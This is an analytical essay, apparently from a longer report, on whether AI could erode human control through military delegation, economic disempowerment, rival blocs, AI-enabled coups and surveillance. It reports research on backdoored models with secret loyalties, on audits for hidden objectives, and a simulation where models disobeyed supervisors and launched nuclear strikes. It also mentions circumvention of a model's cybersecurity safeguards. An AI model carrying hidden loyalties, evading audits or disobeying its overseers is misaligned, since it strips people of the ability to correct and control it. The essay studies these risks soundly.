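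Two details are more worrying than the averages, because they suggest that a commander could not assume such a model had understood its instructions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or that they were aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change what the players did. And GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis.

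The more recent *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares models with students instead of experts. Six recent models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions as the crises went on. But the models' explanations mostly used the language of cooperation and stability, so an officer who judged the advice by its tone could easily miss how severe it was.

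Simulated wargames can show that a model's advice is unstable, changes with wording and may drift from what people would choose, but they cannot show how a real headquarters behaves, with lawyers, allies, slow communications and staff who expect to answer for mistakes. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the report on a NATO Arctic wargame with defence attachés, says that future AI players need leadership dynamics and institutional constraints to behave realistically. More importantly, nearly all of these experiments begin with the model already making the leader's decisions or advising a leader who never answers back. They therefore provide evidence about the consequences of handing over decisions, but evidence about whether armies are doing so has to come from the armies themselves.

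### What armed forces are doing

In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI Acceleration Strategy" to give about 3 million military and civilian staff AI tools at every level of classification. The plan includes projects in battlefield management, intelligence and decision-making. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes Hegseth promising to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Although some of those barriers are presumably pointless paperwork, others may be checks that catch mistakes.

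An incident that spring shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story of 18 September, describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated through the US military during the war with Iran. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

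Ynetnews reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake. One source said the incident "almost started a war".

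People caught the error and had the authority to stop the operation at once, which is evidence against the idea that human review has become a formality. But they caught it late, after the report had passed through the military in a format its readers were used to trusting. The chatbot had no authority over anyone. Its mistake spread because a person put it in the form of an ordinary intelligence report, and the usual signs of doubt, such as an analyst's hesitant wording, may have disappeared on the way. Boarding a ship also takes hours to arrange, whereas a false warning of a missile attack would leave only minutes to catch the mistake.

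In early 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current AI too unreliable. The Pentagon insisted on using the model for any lawful purpose, and declared the company a supply-chain risk when Anthropic would not agree. They disagreed about whether a private supplier or an elected government should set the limits on military use, but neither proposed that AI should command anyone. There is a fair democratic argument for leaving the decision about limits to the government.

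The dispute is still relevant to delegation, because a government that removes its suppliers' restrictions has to rely on its own restraint. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* notes that the dispute also revealed how widely the US military was already using language models. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the military six months to do so. The delay suggests some dependence on one supplier, though switching to another can end it.

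### Agreements and deterrence

International rules could weaken military competition by assuring each side that the other has kept people in its decisions. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject and three, including Russia, voted against. The UN Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty by 2026. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block a text that the others accept.

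Even with a treaty, compliance would be difficult to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced a Cold War ban on the Soviet SS-20 missile, which looked identical from the outside to a permitted one, by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for software. A drone that waits for a human order may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could change it with an update after the inspectors had left.

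The United States and China have so far only made statements. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after their talks included that agreement. In its own account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

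The statements are better than nothing, because each government has now publicly endorsed a standard that others can quote back at it. But the wording is so broad that an officer counts as involved in the decision whether they have 86 seconds to approve a target or spend a day on it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence instead of trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, rivals would preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. In terms of the race model, a state gains little by cutting safety to finish first if its rivals will sabotage its project before it succeeds.

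The proposal is attractive because it does not require goodwill between rivals, but they would have to recognise a bid for dominance in time and roughly agree on what counts as one. Nuclear deterrence had a visible trigger, whereas a large training run looks much the same whether its purpose is commercial or military. A state that expected sabotage might also hide its data centres or automate their defence, which would bring back the pressure for speed. And since no state would sabotage a rival for using a chatbot to sort intelligence, the proposal does little about the ordinary delegation seen in the war with Iran.

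### Tasks or authority

Armed forces have strong reasons to keep control of their weapons. They depend on obedience, and a weapon that might ignore orders endangers its own army first. Officers can go to prison for unlawful attacks, which gives them a personal interest in knowing what they approve. A general who distrusts a new system can usually wait, because a delay of a few minutes seldom loses a war. These are reasons to expect armies to adopt AI more slowly and carefully than a model of racing teams implies.

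The case for continued human control looks strongest for nuclear weapons, because no government gains much by letting software start a war that would destroy it. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons.

But the pledges cover the final decision, which a president makes based on what warning systems and advisers report. Fujimoto and Benz describe a US programme, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, in which AI would sort and analyse incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. One of the programme's stated aims is to connect with nuclear command and control. A leader could therefore keep the sole power to launch while relying on an assessment that no human had put together.

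The preference for obedient weapons also has a limit, because armies can only reject disobedience that they detect. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes in a simulation. This is the closest example in this evidence of AI taking a decision away from people, though it happened in an artificial test. An army that saw such behaviour would probably refuse the system, but it could still adopt one that disobeys only in situations the army had not thought to test.

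The public record shows that militaries have quickly handed many tasks to AI, including finding targets, combining sources and drafting reports, but little authority. When people and the system disagreed over the Chinese ship, the people prevailed within hours. In the Minab strike, commanders relied on a faulty record that other people had failed to correct. In none of these cases did an AI system override a commander, or a commander want to overrule an AI system but find that he could not.

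The record does support the weaker claim that people can keep their authority while becoming less able to use it well. The number of targets has grown much faster than the number of people trained to question them, and competition with China is an openly stated reason to speed up further. This falls well short of subjugation, but it could make a later loss of control harder to notice because officers would still be signing the orders.

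It would help to know how often officers reject their systems' recommendations and how often the officers turn out to be right, but armies do not routinely publish these figures. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that officers are missing frequent mistakes or that the system makes almost none, so an army would need both numbers to know whether its review still worked.

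## Whether economic change and rival blocs weaken people's influence

Most people's influence over governments and companies comes from being needed as workers, taxpayers, customers and police officers, and in many countries also from voting. AI could weaken this influence even if every army kept firm control of its weapons.

Economic fragmentation could affect people's influence in two ways. When countries split into rival blocs, they lose trade and some of their means of reaching agreements. Division within a society may also cause citizens to lose their influence over their rulers.

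### Rival blocs

Governments restrict the supply of AI mainly through export controls. A company needs a licence to sell certain chips to certain buyers, and the government can refuse to grant one. A buyer who cannot get the chips has a reason to make its own, even if they are worse and cost more. Once the buyer can do so, threatening to cut off its supply is no longer effective, and both sides have less trade to lose in a quarrel. China has been building up its own chip industry in response to the American controls of 2022. In February 2025 the European Union announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, partly to depend less on foreign suppliers.

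The number of quantitative restrictions on AI-related goods, such as bans, quotas and licensing rules, rose from 130 in 2012 to nearly 500 in 2024, according to World Trade Organization (WTO) figures published by eTrade for all. This total counts a quota on a minor component the same as a ban on the best chips. Across all goods, the WTO estimated that import measures covered 19.7 per cent of world imports by October 2025, up from 12.6 per cent a year earlier, largely because of new tariffs.

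The blocs are still far from being separate, self-sufficient economies, because the United States and China both depend heavily on the same region for advanced chips. Zee News' *IMF की बड़ी चेतावनी* (2026), a Hindi-language report on the October 2026 outlook of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), says that Taiwan and South Korea supply about 62 per cent of world trade in advanced semiconductors. The United States and China together account for more than 75 per cent of net imports of computing hardware for AI.

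*Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (Aiyar, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an IMF staff paper, estimates that trade fragmentation could cost between 0.2 and 7 per cent of world output in the long term. The low estimate assumes limited barriers and easy adjustment, while the high one comes from a model with two blocs that do not trade at all. If technology also stops spreading between blocs, some countries could lose 8 to 12 per cent. Poorer countries tend to lose most because they have the most to learn from others. The IMF's *The High Cost of Global Economic Fragmentation* (2023) values a 7 per cent loss at about $7.4 trillion, the combined size of the French and German economies.

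The models behind these estimates mostly leave out migration, investment and retaliation, so the true loss could be higher. But the estimates measure lost income, and people could be 7 per cent poorer and still govern themselves. A loss of that size is a little over two years of growth at the 3.1 per cent that the IMF forecasts for 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026).

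The loss of choice matters more for people's influence. Two of the four studies that Aiyar and colleagues compare find larger economic losses when countries outside the main blocs have to trade with only one of them. Such a country would also have less bargaining power, since it could not threaten to trade with another bloc instead. If its hospitals and ministries relied on one bloc's AI, a foreign government could have more power over them than the country's own voters did.

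Separate chip supplies could also make it harder to agree on limits to AI. A cap on the size of training runs, for example, would require a way to count advanced chips. This is easier while a few companies make most of them, because inspectors could start from those companies' sales records. If China made all its own chips, other countries could not count them without its permission. But trade is not essential to an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union traded little with each other and still agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972.

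Rival blocs might offer some protection against rule by AI, although they could also speed up an arms race. An AI system that took over one bloc would have more difficulty taking over another that had its own chips, models and data centres. The protection would be weaker if both blocs had copied the same methods and their flaws.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the US government showed how abruptly a state can cut off access to AI, even for its allies. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models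 off for everyone that evening, though its older models kept working.

The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from performing certain cybersecurity tasks, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that it probably rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence. The department had often used these private letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never to bar all foreigners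 from a product.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 after nineteen days, after agreeing to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations. Meanwhile, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intends to keep its framework for reviewing new models secret.

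The episode is fairly reassuring evidence about AI takeover. Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), switched off its best products within hours of receiving a letter, so officials still had power over the owners, who still controlled the systems. It helped that the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled. No government could have recalled a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, were already on thousands of private computers. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions may help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Many of those companies publish their models' weights, so a policy meant to increase control could leave more of the world using AI that nobody can withdraw.

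The episode is less reassuring about the public's influence. Voters had no published standard by which to judge the decision, and people in other countries had no vote. The order may also have disrupted cooperation on safety. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release, and the order, read literally, barred the institute's British staff from using it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered whether the new framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, allies would have to take American assurances on trust.

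### The argument that people stop being needed

The most developed argument about division within societies is the one that Kulveit and colleagues make in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It requires neither a hostile AI nor a sudden jump in ability, and it consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
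2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what they want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
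5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company can turn profits into lobbying, for example, and lobbying into more profits.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the third claim. States have historically needed taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed states to provide schools and political rights. They give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education and became democracies about two generations later. Companies similarly need staff, who can strike, and customers, who can go elsewhere.

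People could lose influence without deciding to give it up. A company that insists on human review of every decision may lose business to one that does not. A student who expects AI to do a job may never train for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. As an illustration, suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits, and the state taxes both at 30 per cent. AI then doubles output, but wages fall to a tenth of output. Households spend all their after-tax wages, and their total spending stays at 70 units.

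| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 54 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Revenue lost if half of wages stop | 30% | 5% |
| Household spending paid for by wages | 42 | 14 |
| Household spending paid for by dividends or the state | 28 | 56 |

The state's revenue has doubled, and the extra 30 units would just cover the extra 28 that households need from somewhere other than wages. So nobody has to be poorer, but the balance of power has changed. Before, a strike by half the workers would have reduced the state's revenue by at least 30 per cent, and probably by much more, because profits would have fallen too. Now the same strike would reduce it by 5 per cent. Households depend on dividends or state payments for 80 per cent of their spending, up from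 40 per cent. It would be much easier for a government to ignore them.

This does not show that the government would want to. There are also historical reasons to doubt that being needed protects people. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and gave them no political influence. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments are careful not to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Votes and legal rights therefore matter separately from economic usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly reply that pensioners are protected by institutions that workers still pay for and staff. Nobody has yet seen what happens to such institutions when hardly anyone's work is needed.

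### What oil states show

The closest real-world comparison is with oil-funded rentier states. Political scientists have tested for decades whether oil money makes governments less answerable to their people, and the results are mixed.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have similar effects.

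But oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil or minerals. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harmful effect appears only from about 1980, after governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and begun to keep most of the profits. If they are right, oil wealth is a danger mainly when the government collects it.

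Some countries also do not fit the pattern. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. Botswana has depended largely on diamonds, but in 2024 its voters removed a party that had governed for 58 years. In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Thad Dunning argues that resource wealth can even help democracy in very unequal countries, because the rich have less to fear from voters when the state can fund services without taxing them heavily. That could apply to AI, but only if the state controls the profits, because if a few wealthy people own the AI, taxing its profits means taxing them.

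Countries that were democratic before the oil money arrived seem to have done best, which is encouraging for established democracies. However, Norway is a limited test because most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay ordinary taxes. Qatar, where foreigners do most of the work, might be a better comparison for a society that hardly needs its citizens' labour. Qatari citizens receive generous benefits but have almost no power to replace their ruler.

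Oil also differs from AI in that it cannot do anyone's job. An oil-funded government still needs human soldiers, judges and tax inspectors, any of whom can refuse an order. AI could supply both the money and the staff, so the risk to citizens is probably greater than the example of oil states suggests, though people still run all of those states.

### Jobs and wages so far

If people are losing economic leverage, jobs, wages or labour's share of income should eventually fall. There are some weak signs of this. The Stanford researchers who found a relative fall in young workers' employment did not find a similar fall in pay. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to payroll records, and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Its data ended in 2024, before AI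 agents could do much useful work.

Labour's share of income in the United States, excluding farms and government, fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records began in 1947. But most of the decline happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before chatbots, so AI cannot have caused that part. In April 2026 the IMF described strong economic activity in the United States with low employment growth. Automation might produce that pattern, but the labour force was also growing more slowly.

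A 2026 Financial Times column reprinted in The Irish Times argues that economic change will be slow. It cites an International Labour Organization estimate that one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3 per cent of jobs worldwide are in the most exposed category. Exposure means that AI could affect the tasks in a job, so neither figure is a forecast of job losses. The column also notes that electricity took a long time to raise productivity.

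Software is a useful test because AI has advanced further there than in most work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?". Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one step towards a finished product, and someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. The IMF's October 2026 outlook likewise describes large gains in particular tasks but limited effects on the whole economy so far.

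Slow adoption does not depend on democracy, since a dictatorship's factories also take years to reorganise. But it only delays the problem, because the remaining bottlenecks protect workers until AI can do those steps too, and developers are trying to automate them. Vinod Khosla, a technology investor whom the column quotes, expects AI to do 80 per cent of the work in 80 per cent of jobs sooner than most people believe. He stands to profit if he is right, but a few years of small effects do not refute a forecast of rapid change.

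Rising wages would not settle whether people are keeping their influence either. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a model, inspired by the work of Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow for some time as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. A society on that path would see few signs of trouble in its wages until quite late.

### Whether new work would keep people influential

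Economists often answer fears of automation by pointing to new jobs. David Autor and colleagues estimate in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were doing kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. Kulveit and colleagues accept that earlier machines created such work, but argue that they replaced narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones. AI might learn the new tasks as quickly as people do.

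Comparative advantage is a stronger defence, because it can keep people employed even if AI is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 100 contracts or 10 lesson plans, while a person can draft one of either. In the time it takes to write a lesson plan, the AI could draft ten contracts, but the person could draft only one. It therefore makes sense to leave the lesson plans to people, as long as there is not enough AI to do both.

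Comparative advantage means that there is always something useful for people to do, but not that it pays enough to live on. If an AI writes ten lesson plans an hour, and scarce computing power makes that hour cost $200, each plan costs $20. A person who writes one plan an hour can then charge up to $20 for it. If the price of an hour of AI falls to $2, the same person can charge no more than 20 cents. How much people can earn therefore depends largely on whether demand for computing keeps growing faster than supply.

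This defence does not require democracy, but it too is mainly about income. Some jobs, such as nursing, the priesthood or professional football, may survive because customers prefer a human. Those jobs could pay well but still give people little influence over the state, since a government can survive a strike by footballers far more easily than one by its tax collectors or police.

### Whether voters would share out the gains

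Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks voters would not accept mass impoverishment. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, points out that few people in either main American party strictly believe in free markets, and that dislike of AI unites voters across parties. If AI hurt most voters, he argues, the government would have to respond. Growth large enough to cause mass unemployment would also produce the money for a larger safety net.

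The arithmetic in the worked example supports his claim about the money, and Congress has acted quickly before. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, it passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion within weeks, with a unanimous vote in the Senate. But people expected that emergency to end. Job losses from AI might arrive one occupation at a time, with each group of workers too small to force a response.

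Barak says his argument assumes democracy survives, and he is not confident that it will. Legislatures and courts have been slower than presidents to adopt AI. The law did not anticipate what a government could do with it, and AIs working as officials would not leak or resign if told to target the government's opponents. He wants the press, the public and oversight bodies to have powerful AI of their own so that they can keep up.

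Kulveit and colleagues also warn that redistribution makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Alaska has had a mild version of this problem. It has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans then elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature has generally paid less than the old formula would give. Voters could punish politicians for the cut but could not easily reverse it, even in a working democracy where most people still had jobs.

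Another option is for people to own shares in AI companies, directly or through pension funds. This relies more on courts to protect property than on elections. But owning wealth may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost influence to factory owners. They lost it slowly and kept their houses, which most people would find tolerable, but the people who replaced them were human, and being replaced by AI might turn out worse.

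### Who would gain the power

Some critics accept that most people could lose influence but deny that AI would gain it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that the people at the top will keep control if their AI systems do what they want. Kaushik Basu, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, wrote in Mint in 2026 that the more realistic danger is a handful of very rich people using AI to set up a global dictatorship. He proposes a special wealth tax on the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people on low incomes. This, too, would have to happen before the richest citizens become too powerful for governments to tax.

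Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition also acts on the people at the top. An owner who closely supervises his AI systems may lose money to one who doesn't, and a cautious government may fall behind a careless one. Over time, the survivors would be those who had handed over the most decisions to AI. The argument resembles the race model and has the same gap, since an owner whose unsupervised systems waste his money also loses. Handing over decisions also need not be permanent. Shareholders have let professional managers run large companies for more than a century, and they still sometimes sack them.

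The economic argument therefore explains how ordinary people could lose influence much better than it explains how AI could gain authority over everyone. The shareholders' position is secure only while they can find another manager and can tell when they need one. They could lose both abilities if only AI could do the managers' work and read the accounts.

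## Whether misuse leads to lost control or only to harm

In October 2026, hackers got into the refrigeration controls of French supermarkets and warmed some units to more than 50°C, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. The shops had to throw food away, but the hackers gained no say in running the shops or the country.

Most misuse of AI does damage without changing who holds authority. Even a country that lost its power grid for a month would probably still have the same government afterwards. Misuse shifts authority only when someone can then command people who could previously refuse. A leader might use AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped past seizures of power. Surveillance might make opposition too dangerous. Or an attack might frighten a country into granting emergency powers that it never takes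 back. In each case people are in charge at first, so something further would have to happen before AI ruled.

### An attempt to rank the dangers

Martin (2024) sorts misuse by outcome in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk. "War" kills people on a vast scale. "Totalitarianism" is a terrible social order that nobody can change. "Decay" leaves society fragile without any single decisive event. Martin does not score a fourth group, futures that look pleasant but fall far short of what was possible.

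Martin wrote 13 short stories for the first three groups and gave each two scores out of ten. Plausibility is how likely the story is, assuming a world 10 to 20 years ahead in which AI already does much of the work. Severity is the chance that it would end in existential catastrophe, with 10 meaning certainty. These are eight of them:

| Story | Group | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
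| Companies rush out unreliable AI, causing many small harms | Decay | 7 | 2 |
| The rich no longer need anyone else's work, and democracy withers | Totalitarianism | 6 | 4 |
| Cheap AI-designed weapons spread to terrorists | Decay | 5 | 8 |
| A false alarm from an AI monitoring system starts a nuclear war | War | 5 | 7 |
| The United States and China fight over Taiwan with new weapons | War | 4 | 9 |
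| Emergency surveillance in democracies becomes permanent | Totalitarianism | 3 | 4 |
| A company takes over the world with an obedient superintelligent AI | Totalitarianism | 3 | 4 |
| China gains a huge lead in AI and conquers the world | Totalitarianism | 2 | 6 |

The scores rest on what Martin calls "our initial intuition and judgement" and should not be read as probabilities. If a 5 meant 50 per cent and an 8 meant 80 per cent, the terrorism story alone would imply a 40 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, and the expected number of such catastrophes across all 13 stories would be 2.6.

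Martin ranks war first because there have been many wars and the path from war to mass death is clear. Totalitarianism ranks lower because totalitarian states are rare, and Martin found no good evidence that AI would give them the enormous advantage they would need to win everywhere. Martin finds a milder drift towards authoritarian government more plausible.

The ranking cannot show how often misuse would lead to rule by AI, because Martin deliberately left out cases in which AI acts against its operators. Its broad category of "misuse" also includes accidental wars and faulty products. The severity of a harm is a poor guide to whether people lose control, since the survivors of a pandemic that kills half of humanity may still govern themselves.

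In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry offer a more disciplined way to judge such claims. They ask whether an AI system could serve a malicious purpose, how well it would perform, and whether anyone uses it that way. People already use AI for cyberattacks and surveillance. For biological weapons, the public evidence is mostly about performance in tests. The argument about coups is still largely about what would be possible.

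### Seizing power without soldiers

Coups need a lot of cooperation. Powell and Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempts, about half of which failed. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed the fence to get in, 190 of them voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way about six hours after his announcement. The Constitutional Court, which removed him the following April, attributed the outcome partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

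Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power without the help of people who might refuse, because AI could do their work instead.

In the most open version, a president who holds office lawfully tells the army and the civil service to adopt AI, and insists on systems that obey him personally, whatever the law says. Each purchase looks like modernisation. When he later orders the army to close parliament, human soldiers might refuse out of conscience or because they have relatives in the crowd, but the AI systems obey.

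In a more hidden version, someone inside an AI company trains a system to behave normally while secretly serving one person. Davidson and colleagues call this a secret loyalty. Because AI systems help build their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next, and then into ministries and armies that bought the systems without knowing about it.

The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. If one project's AI is far ahead of everyone else's, the few people who control it might have the equivalent of a huge staff of experts in strategy, weapons design and hacking. Outsiders might not know this staff existed, let alone what it was working on.

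These mechanisms can combine, and none requires a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have often been enough for a coup when other forces stood aside. But whoever seizes power must then govern. In Seoul, a few hundred armed robots might have cleared the National Assembly, but they could not have collected taxes or run the courts. A coup that relied on AI throughout would need it to run the government as well as to seize power, and no state is close to that yet.

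Two experiments provide some evidence on secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. So inspectors may be able to find a hidden aim if the company gives them more access than customers have, though a skilled conspirator's hidden loyalty would probably be harder to find than one designed for a research exercise.

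Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit it for secret loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several institutions. Boaz Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, doubts that training AI to refuse will help much, because military and intelligence users will press for models that refuse less. An AI system in a secure facility also has only the information its users give it, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and realise what an order is for.

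Barak also thinks it is undemocratic for a company to build AI that disobeys the government on its own judgement. He wants oversight bodies to have AI, which could read every document. Its owners could erase its memory afterwards, so it could safely see more secrets than a human inspector.

As Barak points out, an AI that never refuses orders will serve any usurper, while one that refuses whenever it thinks best holds a power that nobody voted to give it. But people already expect soldiers to obey orders in general but to refuse an order to fire on parliament. A similarly narrow rule for AI would give it little authority of its own, and seems worth having even if a determined ruler could eventually train the rule away.

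### Making opposition too dangerous

A ruler with good surveillance may never have to order protesters shot. If people expect cameras to identify them, more of them stay at home, and those who do turn up are in greater danger because protesters are safest in large crowds.

The best evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman combined reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government purchases. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the months after local unrest. To test whether the technology worked, they looked at the effect of fine weather, which makes people more likely to protest. Fine weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

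This design is much stronger than a simple comparison of places with and without cameras, because governments do not control the weather. A notable weakness is that the researchers identified unrest from news reports, so if places with more surveillance also had stricter censors, some of the apparent fall in protest may be due to less reporting.

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who are not protesting. Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), studied an earlier Chinese programme of digital policing at county level. Where surveillance increased, local governments arrested more political activists and spent less on public services. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents has less need to spend money on winning the goodwill of everyone else. This resembles the worry about oil states, except that the government needs less consent because it has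 more information about its citizens rather than because it has oil revenue.

Opposition is still possible despite this. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions despite some of the densest surveillance in the world. Police used phone data to trace some of them, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and even more informers for a population of 16 million. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces knew what was happening but did not act.

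The Stasi's failure suggests that surveillance is most dangerous when combined with enforcers who do not refuse orders. By itself, it strengthens police and officials, who can still refuse. Feldstein, in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including about half of the advanced democracies. Courts, elections and the press heavily affect what a government can do with surveillance, so the number of countries or cameras is a weak measure of control.

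### What small groups can do

The emergency route requires an attack frightening enough to change how a country governs itself. Hackers are the obvious candidates to carry one out, because AI already helps them. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an intrusion in which attackers used its models for 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

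In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to develop a way to exploit a previously unknown software flaw and planned to use it on a large scale, according to The Telegraph India's *Five Eyes rings AI cyber war alarm*. Google thinks it may have stopped them in time. In June, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that such attacks could soon overwhelm existing defences.

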